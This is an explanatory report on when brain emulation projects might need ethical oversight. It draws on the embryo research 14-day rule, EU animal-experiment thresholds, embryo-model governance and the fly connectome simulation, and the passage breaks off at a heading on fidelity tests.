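# Developmental landmarks that could trigger oversight of brain emulation projects

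## What is a brain emulation, and what would an oversight gate do?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the parts of a particular nervous system and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic method in Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release for one of his papers. The method is to scan the structure of a particular brain closely and build a software model from the scan. The idea was largely theoretical when Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008. Researchers can now run a model of almost a whole fly brain on an ordinary processor, but nobody is close to doing the same for a mouse.

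Brain emulation projects may soon have to decide, as embryo researchers long have, when something under development needs oversight. A human embryo begins as a few cells and can become a person. For decades, the usual rule was to stop experiments when the primitive streak, a line of cells, appeared at about day 14. An emulation begins as a list of synapse counts and, if the project succeeds, may become something that can suffer. It is an open question whether building one involves a similar event that could trigger oversight.

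### From tissue to running model

Ideally, researchers start with a living animal and record its neurons' activity, often with dyes or proteins that glow when calcium enters a cell. They later use these recordings to tune and check the model. Then they kill the animal, fix the brain chemically and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each slice, software traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that human proofreading for the adult fly brain took 33 person-years. They also estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly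 $100 in recent zebrafish work.

Electron micrographs show where the synapses are but very little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. The modeller has to get those quantities elsewhere. Finally, the modeller gives each neuron an equation, feeds in some input, and has a computer simulate the neurons' activity over time.

One of the simplest equations in use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires a pulse, or spike, if the total reaches a threshold first. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

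dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ, each time neuron j fires

Here vᵢ is the voltage across the membrane of neuron i, and V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV), to which vᵢ returns when there is no input. T, 20 milliseconds (ms), sets how fast it returns. The term gᵢ is the input acting on the neuron, also in mV, and it fades at a rate set by τ, 5 ms. The weight wⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, times 0.275 mV, with a plus sign if j excites its targets and a minus sign if it inhibits them. When vᵢ reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, and vᵢ drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. The spike affects the next neurons 1.8 ms later. Solving the equations with these values shows that about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a spike at the same instant to push a resting neuron over its threshold.

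### What the fly model got right

The wiring in this model comes from measurements by FlyWire, the consortium that mapped the brain of one adult female fly. FlyWire's published map lists 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues worked from an earlier release and modelled 127,400 neurons. A computer inferred from the electron-microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others.

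The team borrowed or assumed most of the rest. Every neuron has the same membrane constants, taken from earlier fly studies, and stays silent until something drives it. The model treats glutamate as always inhibitory. It treats dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory, although in a real brain they change how whole circuits behave. The team left out neuropeptides (slower chemical signals), direct electrical contacts between cells, and internal states such as hunger. They fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, to about 80% of its maximum.

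The results were surprisingly good for such a crude model. The team checked 164 predictions against experiments on real flies, many of which used light to switch chosen neurons on or off, and 91% were correct. The figure drops to 84% without one large screen in which most cell types had no effect, as the model predicted. Sugar input activated MN9 in all of the simulations with the true connection weights but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the weights at random, so the model's success depends on the map. The model also revealed that a class of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to attraction suppresses feeding.

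That last result, however, depends on one of the guesses, that glutamate inhibits neurons. If it excites them instead, the predicted suppression disappears. The tests also covered only two behaviours, feeding and grooming the antennae, in trials that lasted one simulated second and began with no neurons firing. They are good evidence that a wiring map can reproduce a reflex, but little evidence about anything else a fly does.

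### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

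The line is harder to draw in practice. The web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires a "minimal brain emulation" to include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent different cell types, and run at the speed of neuronal spiking. The fly model meets most of these requirements, but its only cell types are excitatory and inhibitory neurons. It has about 91% of the neurons in the published map, which is enough to count as a "whole brain" under the full report's 90% threshold but not under the web summary's 95% threshold.

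Passing such a bar does not make an emulation accurate, as the same team point out. It only makes the model a candidate.

### Where the work stands

The position in late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, was this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten datasets from different individuals | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
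| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain with nerve cord | Nearly the whole brain, spiking |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

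In the bottom row, one group has run a network of 86 billion neurons, at least 65 times slower than real time. It is by far the biggest model in the table, but it has a much weaker claim to be an emulation than the fly model because the group took its connections from brain scans that cannot resolve individual synapses.

Most of the news since then concerns flies. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a fly-brain model moving a simulated body, though the model cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of the complete male fly map, "the largest brain map to date". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over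 five years, and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. If that model learns only to match recordings, without using a wiring map, it will be a simulation in the sense above.

### Why anyone would want a gate

In this report, a system has *experience*, or *consciousness*, if there is something it is like to be that system. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A *landmark* is an observable event or property in an embryo, a tissue or an emulation that could trigger a rule. A *gate* is a point at which work must stop until a review allows it to continue.

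In an interview carried by MacSurfer, Sandberg says that regulations are very strict about pinching a rat's tail, which makes the rat squeal and run off. To illustrate his worry, he imagines doing the same to a simulated rat in a computer lab, using virtual-reality gloves. Laws on animal research protect living animals, so they don't cover the simulated rat.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers would, as a precaution, treat an emulated animal as if it had the moral standing of the original. Hurting a rat is wrong because the rat suffers, and its suffering presumably depends on the brain activity that a successful emulation copies. Nobody can yet show whether the copy suffers, and it is better to protect a program unnecessarily than to risk being cruel to one that can suffer. Laboratories could also apply their existing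 animal standards instead of inventing new ones.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* supports one step of this reasoning by arguing that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, being made of silicon would not in itself lower the emulated rat's moral status. Some philosophers hold that a mind needs living tissue, and if they are right, the emulated rat has no psychology to protect. But Sandberg's principle still applies, because it is meant for cases where it is uncertain whether an emulation has a mind.

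Its main weakness is that it assumes a finished copy. An emulation project spends years with something that resembles the original in only a few respects. The fly model responds to sugar like a fly, but it has no hunger and does nothing unless someone stimulates it. The principle offers no way to tell whether such a model should get the standing of a fly, some fraction of that, or none, or when during construction the answer changes. It also inherits the gaps in the animal rules, which place few restrictions on work with invertebrates, including worms and flies, the animals whose emulation is furthest along.

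An oversight gate requires a project to stop at an agreed event and let someone outside the project examine what it has made. It does not require anyone to settle the moral status of a partial mouse emulation. One reason to agree on the event early is that emulations can be "instantiated several times, stopped, deleted, restored from backups", as Sandberg puts it in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, so one badly designed experiment could run in a thousand copies. Another is that the field is still small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and rules agreed now would reach most of them.

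### Two tests for a landmark

*Measurability* is whether an outsider can check that the landmark has occurred, and whether two checkers would agree. Software is easy to check in one way, since anyone with the code and the logs can read the state of every simulated neuron. The difficulty tends to be in defining the landmark. For example, two competent checkers would disagree about whether the fly model "covers the whole brain" if one used the 90% bar and the other the 95% bar.

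A landmark passes the *tracking* test if it is present when experience is present and absent when experience is absent. This test is much harder than the other, because no instrument detects experience. The evidence has to come from cases where we can judge in some other way whether experience is present, such as those of people who can report what they felt. Someone then has to argue that the evidence also applies to software.

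A landmark can give a false alarm by appearing in a system that feels nothing, or a miss by being absent from a system that feels something. A model can make both kinds of error and still score well overall, as the large screen in the fly study shows. Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly lift its proboscis. Of the 11 the model picked, 10 did, and so did 4 of the 95 it passed over. It was about 95% correct overall, with only one false alarm, but it missed 4 of the 14 cell types that caused the movement. Driving the simulated cells harder added five more false alarms. The experimenters could find these errors by watching the proboscis, but a review board would have no comparable way to check its judgments about experience.

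A miss leaves a system that can suffer with no protection, possibly in many copies. The Oxford philosopher Saad says acceptable AI development must avoid both mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration and creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity. A false alarm wastes time and money, and may also harm animals. Emulations could replace some experiments on living animals, but a laboratory whose model is stuck in review may go back to using mice, which can almost certainly feel pain. Too many false alarms would also lead researchers to treat the gate as a formality.

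Let p be the probability that a system is sentient, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. Stopping for review is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, any chance of sentience above 1% justifies a stop. Nobody has trustworthy figures for M or p, but F depends largely on what the gate does. A two-week review makes F small, so a landmark only loosely connected to experience may be good enough. A permanent stop, like the one embryo researchers faced at day 14, makes F large and requires a much better landmark.

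## Why did the primitive streak work as a limit on embryo research?

A fertilised human egg divides into a cluster of cells, and at first any of them could form any part of the embryo or its supporting tissues. By the end of the first week the cluster has become a hollow ball. Its outer layer will form much of the placenta, and a clump of cells inside will form the body and part of the yolk sac. Around day six or seven the embryo begins to burrow into the lining of the womb. A week later, the cells that will make the body still lie in a flat sheet, with no visible head end, tail end or midline.

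The primitive streak is a groove that forms in this sheet. During gastrulation, cells move towards the groove, sink through it and spread out underneath, turning one layer into three. The outer layer forms the skin and nervous system, the middle layer forms muscle, bone and blood, and the inner layer forms the lining of the gut and lungs. The groove also establishes the embryo's symmetry, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. The embryo has no nerve cells yet. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, starts to close about a week later.

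The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days or past the appearance of the primitive streak, "whichever occurs first", according to a 2026 Nuffield Council on Bioethics briefing for Parliament. The count starts when the process of creating the embryo begins. A laboratory must stop on day 13 if the streak appears then, and on day 14 even if no streak has appeared. The committee that proposed the limit put the streak at about day 15, so the 14-day limit would usually apply first.

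### From a US advisory board to a British law

The 14-day limit predates the argument based on the primitive streak. It appears in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was then less than a year old, and the department wanted to know whether it should fund IVF research. According to a later summary by the National Academies, the board held that an embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily the full legal and moral rights of a person, and that research was acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation.

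A news report from the time, Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board*, describes those 14 days as the period before implantation. This is slightly inaccurate, since implantation starts around day 7 and finishes around day 14. The board tied its limit to implantation rather than to the primitive streak, which later made the limit famous.

In July 1982 the British government set up its own inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards (Hansard, 1984). The 16-member committee asked how embryos should be treated and left aside the question of when a human life or a person begins. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the decision to base the limit on the primitive streak to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The report was published on 18 July 1984. Six years later Parliament wrote the rule into law and created a regulator,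 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to enforce it. A laboratory now needs a licence for a specific purpose, a clear endpoint for each experiment, and records that an inspector can audit. Anyone who grows an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

### The reasons given for the limit

One reason was that an embryo can split into identical twins until about the time the streak forms, but almost never does afterwards. If moral protection belongs to individuals, an embryo without a streak is arguably not yet a definite individual to protect. The streak also sets the body axis, which supports the same argument because an embryo with one streak normally develops into one body.

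This reasoning has never persuaded everyone. An embryo that might become two people does not obviously matter less than one that will become a single person. Many people value an embryo for what it could become, and it has that potential from fertilisation, so for them the streak changes nothing. A prominent Christian view is that embryos must be protected from the moment of conception, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes in a companion briefing on the ethics of the rule.

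The committee's other main reason was sentience, which it understood as the ability to feel pain. An embryo with no nervous system cannot feel pain. The committee also considered two limits based on the nervous system itself. One was the closing of the neural tube, at about day 22 or 23. The other was the point when the nervous system starts to function, which was more relevant to pain, but in the early 1980s nobody could measure when that happened, so it could not serve as a legal limit.

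The biology narrows the limit to a range of a few days, but someone has to choose the exact day. Warnock said the number was arbitrary in the sense that it might have been a different one, "though not very greatly different", according to Cook, in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She wanted a limit that people could apply: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, from the charity Progress Educational Trust (PET), similarly reports that she preferred a number of days to a stage of development because a successful law needs certainty. A US federal ethics council later proposed a limit somewhere between 10 and 14 days, according to *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*.

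### What made the streak usable

Four properties made this limit practical, and they are a reasonable checklist for any landmark in brain emulation.

The appearance of the primitive streak is a single visible event. An embryologist can see under a microscope whether the groove is there, and a second will nearly always agree. A limit at the point where an embryo becomes "complex" would have led to persistent disputes, because complexity increases gradually.

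The streak also has *a fixed place in the sequence of development*. In human embryos, it always forms before any neurons do. An inspector who finds no streak therefore knows that the embryo has no neural tube, brain or working nerve cells. Because the order never varies, an early event that is easy to see can stand in for a later one that is hard to see.

The *countable date* is a backup for the streak and usually takes its place. By one estimate that the Nuffield Council cites, patients in the UK donated more than 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019. No regulator could have examined each of them for a groove, but a regulator can check a logbook. The date works only because embryos develop at roughly the same speed and have a clear day zero. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018) describes a broader version of the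 rule that also covers anything at the stage a 14-day-old embryo would normally have reached. That wording helps with structures that have no date of fertilisation, such as embryo models grown from stem cells.

Finally, the limit leaves *a wide margin* before a fetus might feel anything. Scientists disagree by months about when feeling might begin, but every serious estimate falls long after day 14. People on different sides of that dispute can therefore accept the same limit, and a mistake of a day or two in applying it could not hurt anyone. Some Jewish and Islamic authorities also find research in the first two weeks easier to accept because they hold that the soul arrives at 40 days or later, though many still attach conditions to it.

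The primitive streak is not a sign of experience, and the Warnock committee never presented it as one. The committee said that day 14 is not the moment when an embryo suddenly acquires moral status. On the two tests in the previous section, the streak does very well on measurability but hardly tracks experience. As a detector of experience, it would give a false alarm for every embryo that reached it. It prevents misses only because embryos develop in a fixed order and the streak appears long before experience could plausibly begin.

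### Why the limit is now under pressure

When the rule was new, nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than five or six days, so the law forbade something that was already impossible. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos for about 12 to 14 days (accounts differ slightly) and then destroyed them. Laboratories have since grown monkey embryos to about day 27.

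It is less clear that anyone could do the same with human embryos. Peter Thompson, the chief executive of the HFEA, says it is "increasingly possible" to sustain them beyond 14 days. But reviews for the Nuffield Council found no study that had done so, even in the few jurisdictions where it might be legal. The embryos in the 2016 experiments grew without maternal tissue and did not reproduce every aspect of normal development, so a culture that keeps cells alive for three weeks may still not accurately reflect what happens in the womb.

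The scientific argument for allowing research past day 14 is that it could fill a gap in knowledge about the following two weeks, when major organs begin to form and some birth defects and miscarriages may originate. Researchers can study embryos up to day 14, and from around day 28 they can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion, although the supply is small. Cook reports the bioethicist Sophia McCully's further argument that the current law is inconsistent, because it permits abortion well after day 14 and research on the resulting tissue, yet forbids studying a two-week-old embryo that nobody ever intended to implant. Opponents reply that work on days 7 to 14 has barely begun and that scientists should first show what they can learn from it.

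In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose voluntary guidelines many laboratories follow, replaced its ban on growing embryos past 14 days with case-by-case review. In 2024 Thompson told a PET conference that the HFEA, the British regulator, wanted a new limit of 28 days, as PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* describes. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in the UK, 48% favoured extending the limit to as much as 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it at 14, 10% wanted to ban embryo research, and 23% did not know.

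Only Parliament can change the UK limit, however, and it had not done so by early December 2026. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics promised the final report of its review for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published it. On its web page *Public dialogue*, updated on 3 December, the council still asks whether it is time to revisit the rule. France may also change its rules, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considers what the next revision of the country's bioethics law could mean for embryos and embryo models.

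### Drawing a line before science can reach it

The inequality in the previous section helps explain this history. It implies that the less likely sentience is, the smaller the losses from a stop must be for it to be worthwhile. At day 14 the probability of sentience, p, is practically zero, so concern about suffering could justify a permanent stop only if the losses were practically zero too, as they were for 26 years. After 2016 the losses started to grow while p stayed the same, and scientists began to ask for a later limit.

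The pressure also exposed differences between the reasons people had for supporting the same date. Someone who cares only about pain can accept day 28 fairly easily, because by then the embryo has the beginnings of a brain and spinal cord but nothing resembling a working brain. Someone who thinks that a human individual begins with the streak has no reason to accept day 28, or even day 16. While nobody could grow embryos past day 14, both could support the same rule without finding out how much they disagreed.

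A 28-day limit does not correspond to an event like the streak. It seems to be based mainly on when other tissue becomes available, which is a sensible reason for a research policy but has little to do with the embryo's moral status. A 28-day limit would also leave a much narrower margin than the old limit did.

Critics of an extension see a slippery slope. They doubt that the next limit would hold any better if Parliament moves this one as soon as scientists can reach it. The bioethicist Sarah Chan sees the 14-day rule more favourably, as a point where society pauses, looks at what has changed and decides whether to go on. A decade with no reported breach and no change to the law fits her view quite well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because technical obstacles may have held researchers back as much as the law did.

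The case for setting limits on brain emulation early is still strong. People agree more readily to a limit that does not yet restrict them, and as a result embryo research operated under a clear rule for decades. But those who set a limit should record why they chose it and who may change it. Otherwise, people will start arguing about its purpose just when a project is about to cross it.

### Two landmarks from animal research

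European Union law on animal experiments already uses developmental landmarks that are more closely related to suffering than the primitive streak is. Directive 2010/63 protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. It covers larval fish and amphibians once they feed independently, and mammalian fetuses from the last third of their normal development.

Independent feeding is a proxy for a nervous system that works as a whole. A newly hatched zebrafish lives off its yolk and can survive for a while without doing much. To feed itself, it has to use its senses, brain and muscles together to see prey, steer towards it, strike and swallow. Zebrafish can do this about five days after fertilisation at normal laboratory temperatures, and in practice laboratories go by age, much as embryologists do.

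Independent feeding is a far from perfect proxy for the ability to feel. Zebrafish dart away from a touch days before they can feed. That may be only a reflex, but the feeding threshold can't settle whether they feel anything at that age. The threshold also affects which experiments people run. Many laboratories plan zebrafish tests to finish before day five because younger fish fall outside the rules. An emulation project could likewise build everything up to a landmark and stop just short of it.

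The last-third rule is a proxy for when the brain is mature enough that pain is realistically possible. The directive's preamble cites scientific evidence that fetuses at this stage face an increased risk of pain, suffering and distress. Applying the rule to any mammal takes only a mating date and some arithmetic. But mammals are born at very different levels of maturity. A mouse pregnancy lasts about 20 days, so protection begins around day 13 or 14, and the pups are born blind, deaf and hairless. A guinea pig pregnancy lasts about 68 days, so protection begins around day 45, and the young are born with open eyes and can run about within hours. The same fraction of pregnancy therefore corresponds to quite different stages of brain development, which makes the rule a rough proxy for the possibility of pain.

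An experiment that crosses either of these thresholds can go ahead if the researchers get the project authorised, show that the expected benefits justify the harm, and keep pain to a minimum. The thresholds work much more like a checkpoint than the 14-day rule does, so a false alarm does less harm. The directive also covers younger animals if the researchers intend to let them live past the threshold and the procedure is likely to cause suffering after that point. For example, a laboratory that injures a two-day-old zebrafish embryo and then raises the fish to day ten cannot avoid review on the grounds that the injury came before the threshold.

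## Does an emulation pass through stages in a fixed order?

A fruit fly takes about ten days to develop from an egg into an adult, and its nervous system forms in much the same order in every fly. Shiu and colleagues built their fly model from the wiring of one adult, so the simulated brain had every neuron and connection it would ever have when the first run began. It had no early, harmless stage that an inspector could have looked for.

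The model has an adult fly's feeding circuit but no hunger, and an adult's wiring but no ability to learn, so it is incomplete in a different way from a young fly. Its builders could add hunger or learning first, or both at once, and could later remove either. An embryo always forms its primitive streak before any neurons, but the order in which an emulation gains its features depends largely on its builders' plans.

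### Three ways to build a model brain

The fly model's builders worked by *copying a scanned individual*. Some steps must happen in order, since nobody can trace neurons before imaging the tissue. But this work produces only images and tables. When the modeller adds the equations and starts the program, an entire adult circuit becomes active at once.

The builders then choose what to connect. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly whose brain model receives simulated visual activity, but this activity had so little influence on the fly's behaviour that the team calls it "somewhat 'decorative'". In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object also activate neurons that trigger escape, but the team had not yet connected escape to the body. An assessor would therefore find an escape response in the brain model but not in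 the body.

*Building a generic brain from statistics* means choosing how many neurons of each type to include and connecting them at random according to estimated probabilities. Zanichelli and colleagues grade wiring on a scale from arbitrary connections, through simple and complex statistical rules, to a verified connectome. A generic model is not strictly an emulation, because it does not copy a particular brain, but it could raise the same worries. It can also reach full size before anything else about it is accurate, as the human-sized network with estimated wiring did.

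*Simulating growth* starts from a few cells or a very young nervous system and applies rules for how cells divide, move, extend fibres, and gain and lose synapses. Only this route involves development in the biological sense. If the rules were accurate, events would occur in a reliable order, and a landmark from embryology might apply to the software. The worm suits this approach because researchers have mapped worm nervous systems at five stages of development, and a modeller could check the simulated growth against each. But the modeller could also start the simulation halfway through development.

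Projects also mix these routes. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that other researchers had built the visual part of Eon's fly from a circuit template and trained it on a task. That part does not copy one fly's visual system. A network acquires abilities gradually in training, but a different task could produce them in a different order.

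### Embryo models that skip stages

Stem-cell biologists have already faced a version of this problem with embryo models, which imitate part or all of an early embryo. One kind, the gastruloid, models development from about day 14 to day 21, according to *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026). A gastruloid does not start as a fertilised egg and lacks the tissues that would form a placenta, so the number of days it has spent in a dish is a poor guide to the stage it has reached.

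Aach and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features*, argued that no adjustment to the 14-day rule would fix this. They expected that researchers would soon be able to assemble the embryo's three layers directly, for instance by 3D printing. The resulting structure would develop nerve tissue without forming a primitive streak, so a rule triggered by the streak would never apply to it.

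They had found a similar gap in their own laboratory. In 2011 they injected human stem cells into mouse embryos that they had stripped of living cells, hoping that chemical signals left in the scaffold would turn the stem cells into many tissues at once. They then realised that if this worked, a simple heart might begin to nourish a simple brain. They asked their institution's oversight committee for advice, and it found that the experiments broke no existing guideline. The team later gave up, largely because they could not get enough fluid through the scaffolds to supply the tissue.

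Aach and colleagues compare the 14-day rule to a stop sign on a highway, which has no effect once vehicles can leave the road. They would instead tie limits as directly as possible to the features that cause moral concern. For pain, the relevant feature would be a working pathway from pain-sensing cells to the cortex. As an illustration, they suggest requiring that at least two types of neuron on that pathway be missing or inactive, so that the pathway would still be broken if one of them appeared by accident. They do not think the rule needs to change for ordinary embryos, which do not skip the primitive streak.

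This approach suits a copied brain in one respect, because someone with a connectome can delete chosen neurons exactly, while a biologist can only steer how tissue develops. But placing a fence requires knowing where the boundary is. Aach and colleagues could start from a rough map of the human pain pathway, and they still warned that pain might occur without the whole pathway. Nobody has a comparable map of what produces experience in software, or knows whether anything does, so a limit tied "as directly as possible" to experience may still be rather indirect.

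### Letting researchers name the endpoint

*Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why counting days fails. Embryo models can skip stages such as fertilisation and implantation, they may not develop at a predictable pace, and some contain only part of the tissue that an embryo would have at the same stage. All three reasons apply even more strongly to emulations.

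Their alternative relies on researchers usually knowing which part of development they want to imitate. A team would state in advance where its experiment will end, which could be the appearance of a certain cell type or structure, and how and how often it will check whether the model has reached that point. A committee would judge whether the endpoint is reasonable, and going further would require another review. The International Society for Stem Cell Research already asks for something similar. Its 2025 guidelines tie the permitted period of growth to developmental milestones and require a new review for any extension, as Lewis and Holm (2026) explain in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*.

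An emulation team could do the same, and might find it easier because it would know when it was about to add a feature. For example, it could apply to build a mouse brain model with fixed synapses and no body, then return to the committee before adding either plasticity or a body. But this approach could miss effects that emerge without anyone adding them. Moris and colleagues note that retinal and cortical cells may matter little separately but more once they form a circuit that can process what the retina detects. They therefore want committees to consider several features together, including how far a model integrates different organs and whether it could form working neural circuits.

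A project can also escape review unintentionally when its parts are integrated. Lewis and Holm describe a laboratory that develops the components of an embryo model under separate protocols, none of which obviously leads to an embryo model. They propose that researchers should have to consult the committee when they plan to combine the parts into something more like an embryo. Eon also built its fly from separate parts, joining a brain model, a visual model and a body that different groups had developed for their own scientific purposes. Nobody would expect a model of a fly's leg joints to need an ethics review. A review of the joined system would be easier to defend, though it might be brief for a fly model this crude.

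Moris and colleagues also see a difficulty with workarounds such as growing an advanced model in anaesthetic so that it can't sense anything. The model's capacities are then "merely suppressed rather than absent", and it is unclear how to treat such a model. Suppression is normal in software. A builder may write the code for learning and leave it switched off, or run a complete pain circuit with its input set to zero. Changing one setting would restore the function in the next run. An endpoint of "no learning" should therefore specify whether the learning code may exist at all.

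### Two tiers and a fixed principle

A proposal from January 2026 combines landmarks with dates. Its lower tier would let embryo models develop until the neural tube closes, or until they have both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that later form vertebrae and muscle. An ordinary embryo reaches this point at about day 28. The upper tier would allow work up to the equivalent of day 56, with stricter oversight. Under both tiers, no embryo model should ever become able to experience sensations such as pain.

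Day 56 leaves some margin before pain may be possible. Moris and colleagues report that sensitivity to touch appears at around eight weeks, which is about day 56, but the earliest estimates they cite for possible pain perception start at 12 weeks, and many scientists put it at 22 to 24 weeks. The proposal can use day equivalents because embryo models still imitate a known sequence, though unevenly. A copied adult brain has no equivalent of day 28 because it starts at the end of that sequence.

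The fixed principle is harder still to transfer. Sentience is not the purpose of an embryo model, so researchers lose little if it is forbidden. But an accurate emulation of a mouse might be sentient because it is accurate, and a rule against sentience could then prevent the project from succeeding. Some builders openly want their emulations to have experiences. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) looks forward to human uploads that would "feel like you". The principle could still govern early projects that aim to reproduce a reflex or test a method. For later ones, a society would have to decide whether to allow sentient emulations, and on what terms.

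### What a project passes through

The project that builds an emulation might pass through fixed stages even if the emulation does not. The roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out levels of success. The right-hand column of the table below adds how well an outsider could check each level.

| Level | What the project has achieved | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
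| 1a and 1b | A list of the brain's parts; a complete scan | Yes, from the files |
| 2 | A database that matches the scan to the parts | Yes, from the files |
| 3 | A running model with brain-like activity, such as deep sleep or waking | Mostly, by comparison with recordings |
| 4 | The full behaviour and learning ability of the species | Only after long testing |
| 5 | Activity recognisably like that of one particular brain | Only with records of the original |
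| 6a | The ability to fill a person's social role | Yes, by trial |
| 6b | Experience of the same kind as the original's | No accepted test |
| 6c | Survival of the original person | No accepted test |

Level 2 most resembles the primitive streak. It is easy to verify, and a project that copies a scanned brain has to reach it before it can run a complete copy, so a limit there would leave a margin before that point. However, it would be another limit that covers only one route to emulation, since a team that generates its wiring from statistics never needs a complete scan. It would also be odd to restrict the database for its own sake, because scientists can use it for many purposes that involve no simulation.

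Level 3 is a serious candidate for a trigger because it is the lowest level at which anything runs and its examples are measurable. Level 4 comes too late, because a model could suffer long before it showed everything a mouse can do and learn. Level 5 concerns resemblance to an individual, which matters for privacy and identity but has little to do with whether the model feels anything. A rule about experience would ideally use level 6b, but Sandberg and Bostrom set all of level 6 aside because of its conceptual difficulties.

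An emulation may also reach several of the numbered levels at once. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some scale, finer than whole brain regions but coarser than atoms, a complete enough description of the parts will produce the higher levels. If they are right, a team with an adequate database could reach levels 3, 4 and 5 in its first successful run, and possibly 6b as well. Testers would still confirm the levels one at a time, even though the emulation had reached them together.

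Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop behind the roadmap, goes further and denies in MIRI's *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) that the document is a roadmap at all, because it deals almost entirely with acquiring structural data. It largely leaves out system identification, which means finding out how an unknown system turns inputs into outputs. That work may involve many partly successful runs, each a model that somewhat resembles a brain. These attempts need oversight at least as much as the finished emulation does, and the roadmap's levels hardly describe them.

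The roadmap has a separate scale for detail, with eleven levels from high-level software modules down to quantum physics. Most workshop participants guessed that emulation would need a level somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. The detail required can fall as emulations improve, so it is an unreliable measure of developmental stage. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need more detail than mature ones, because researchers will not yet know what they can safely leave out. An oversight trigger set at a certain level of detail could therefore cover the early attempts but not the better models that followed.

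The field does tend to progress from small nervous systems to large ones. At a 2023 meeting in Oxfordshire, a working group proposed to emulate the simplest neural system it could find, verify that the copy had captured a memory, and then move on to more complex systems (Foresight Institute, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023). This order would give regulators some warning, since a convincing worm emulation would probably come before a convincing mouse emulation. But the order is only a sensible habit that a well-funded team could ignore.

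### Fidelity tests

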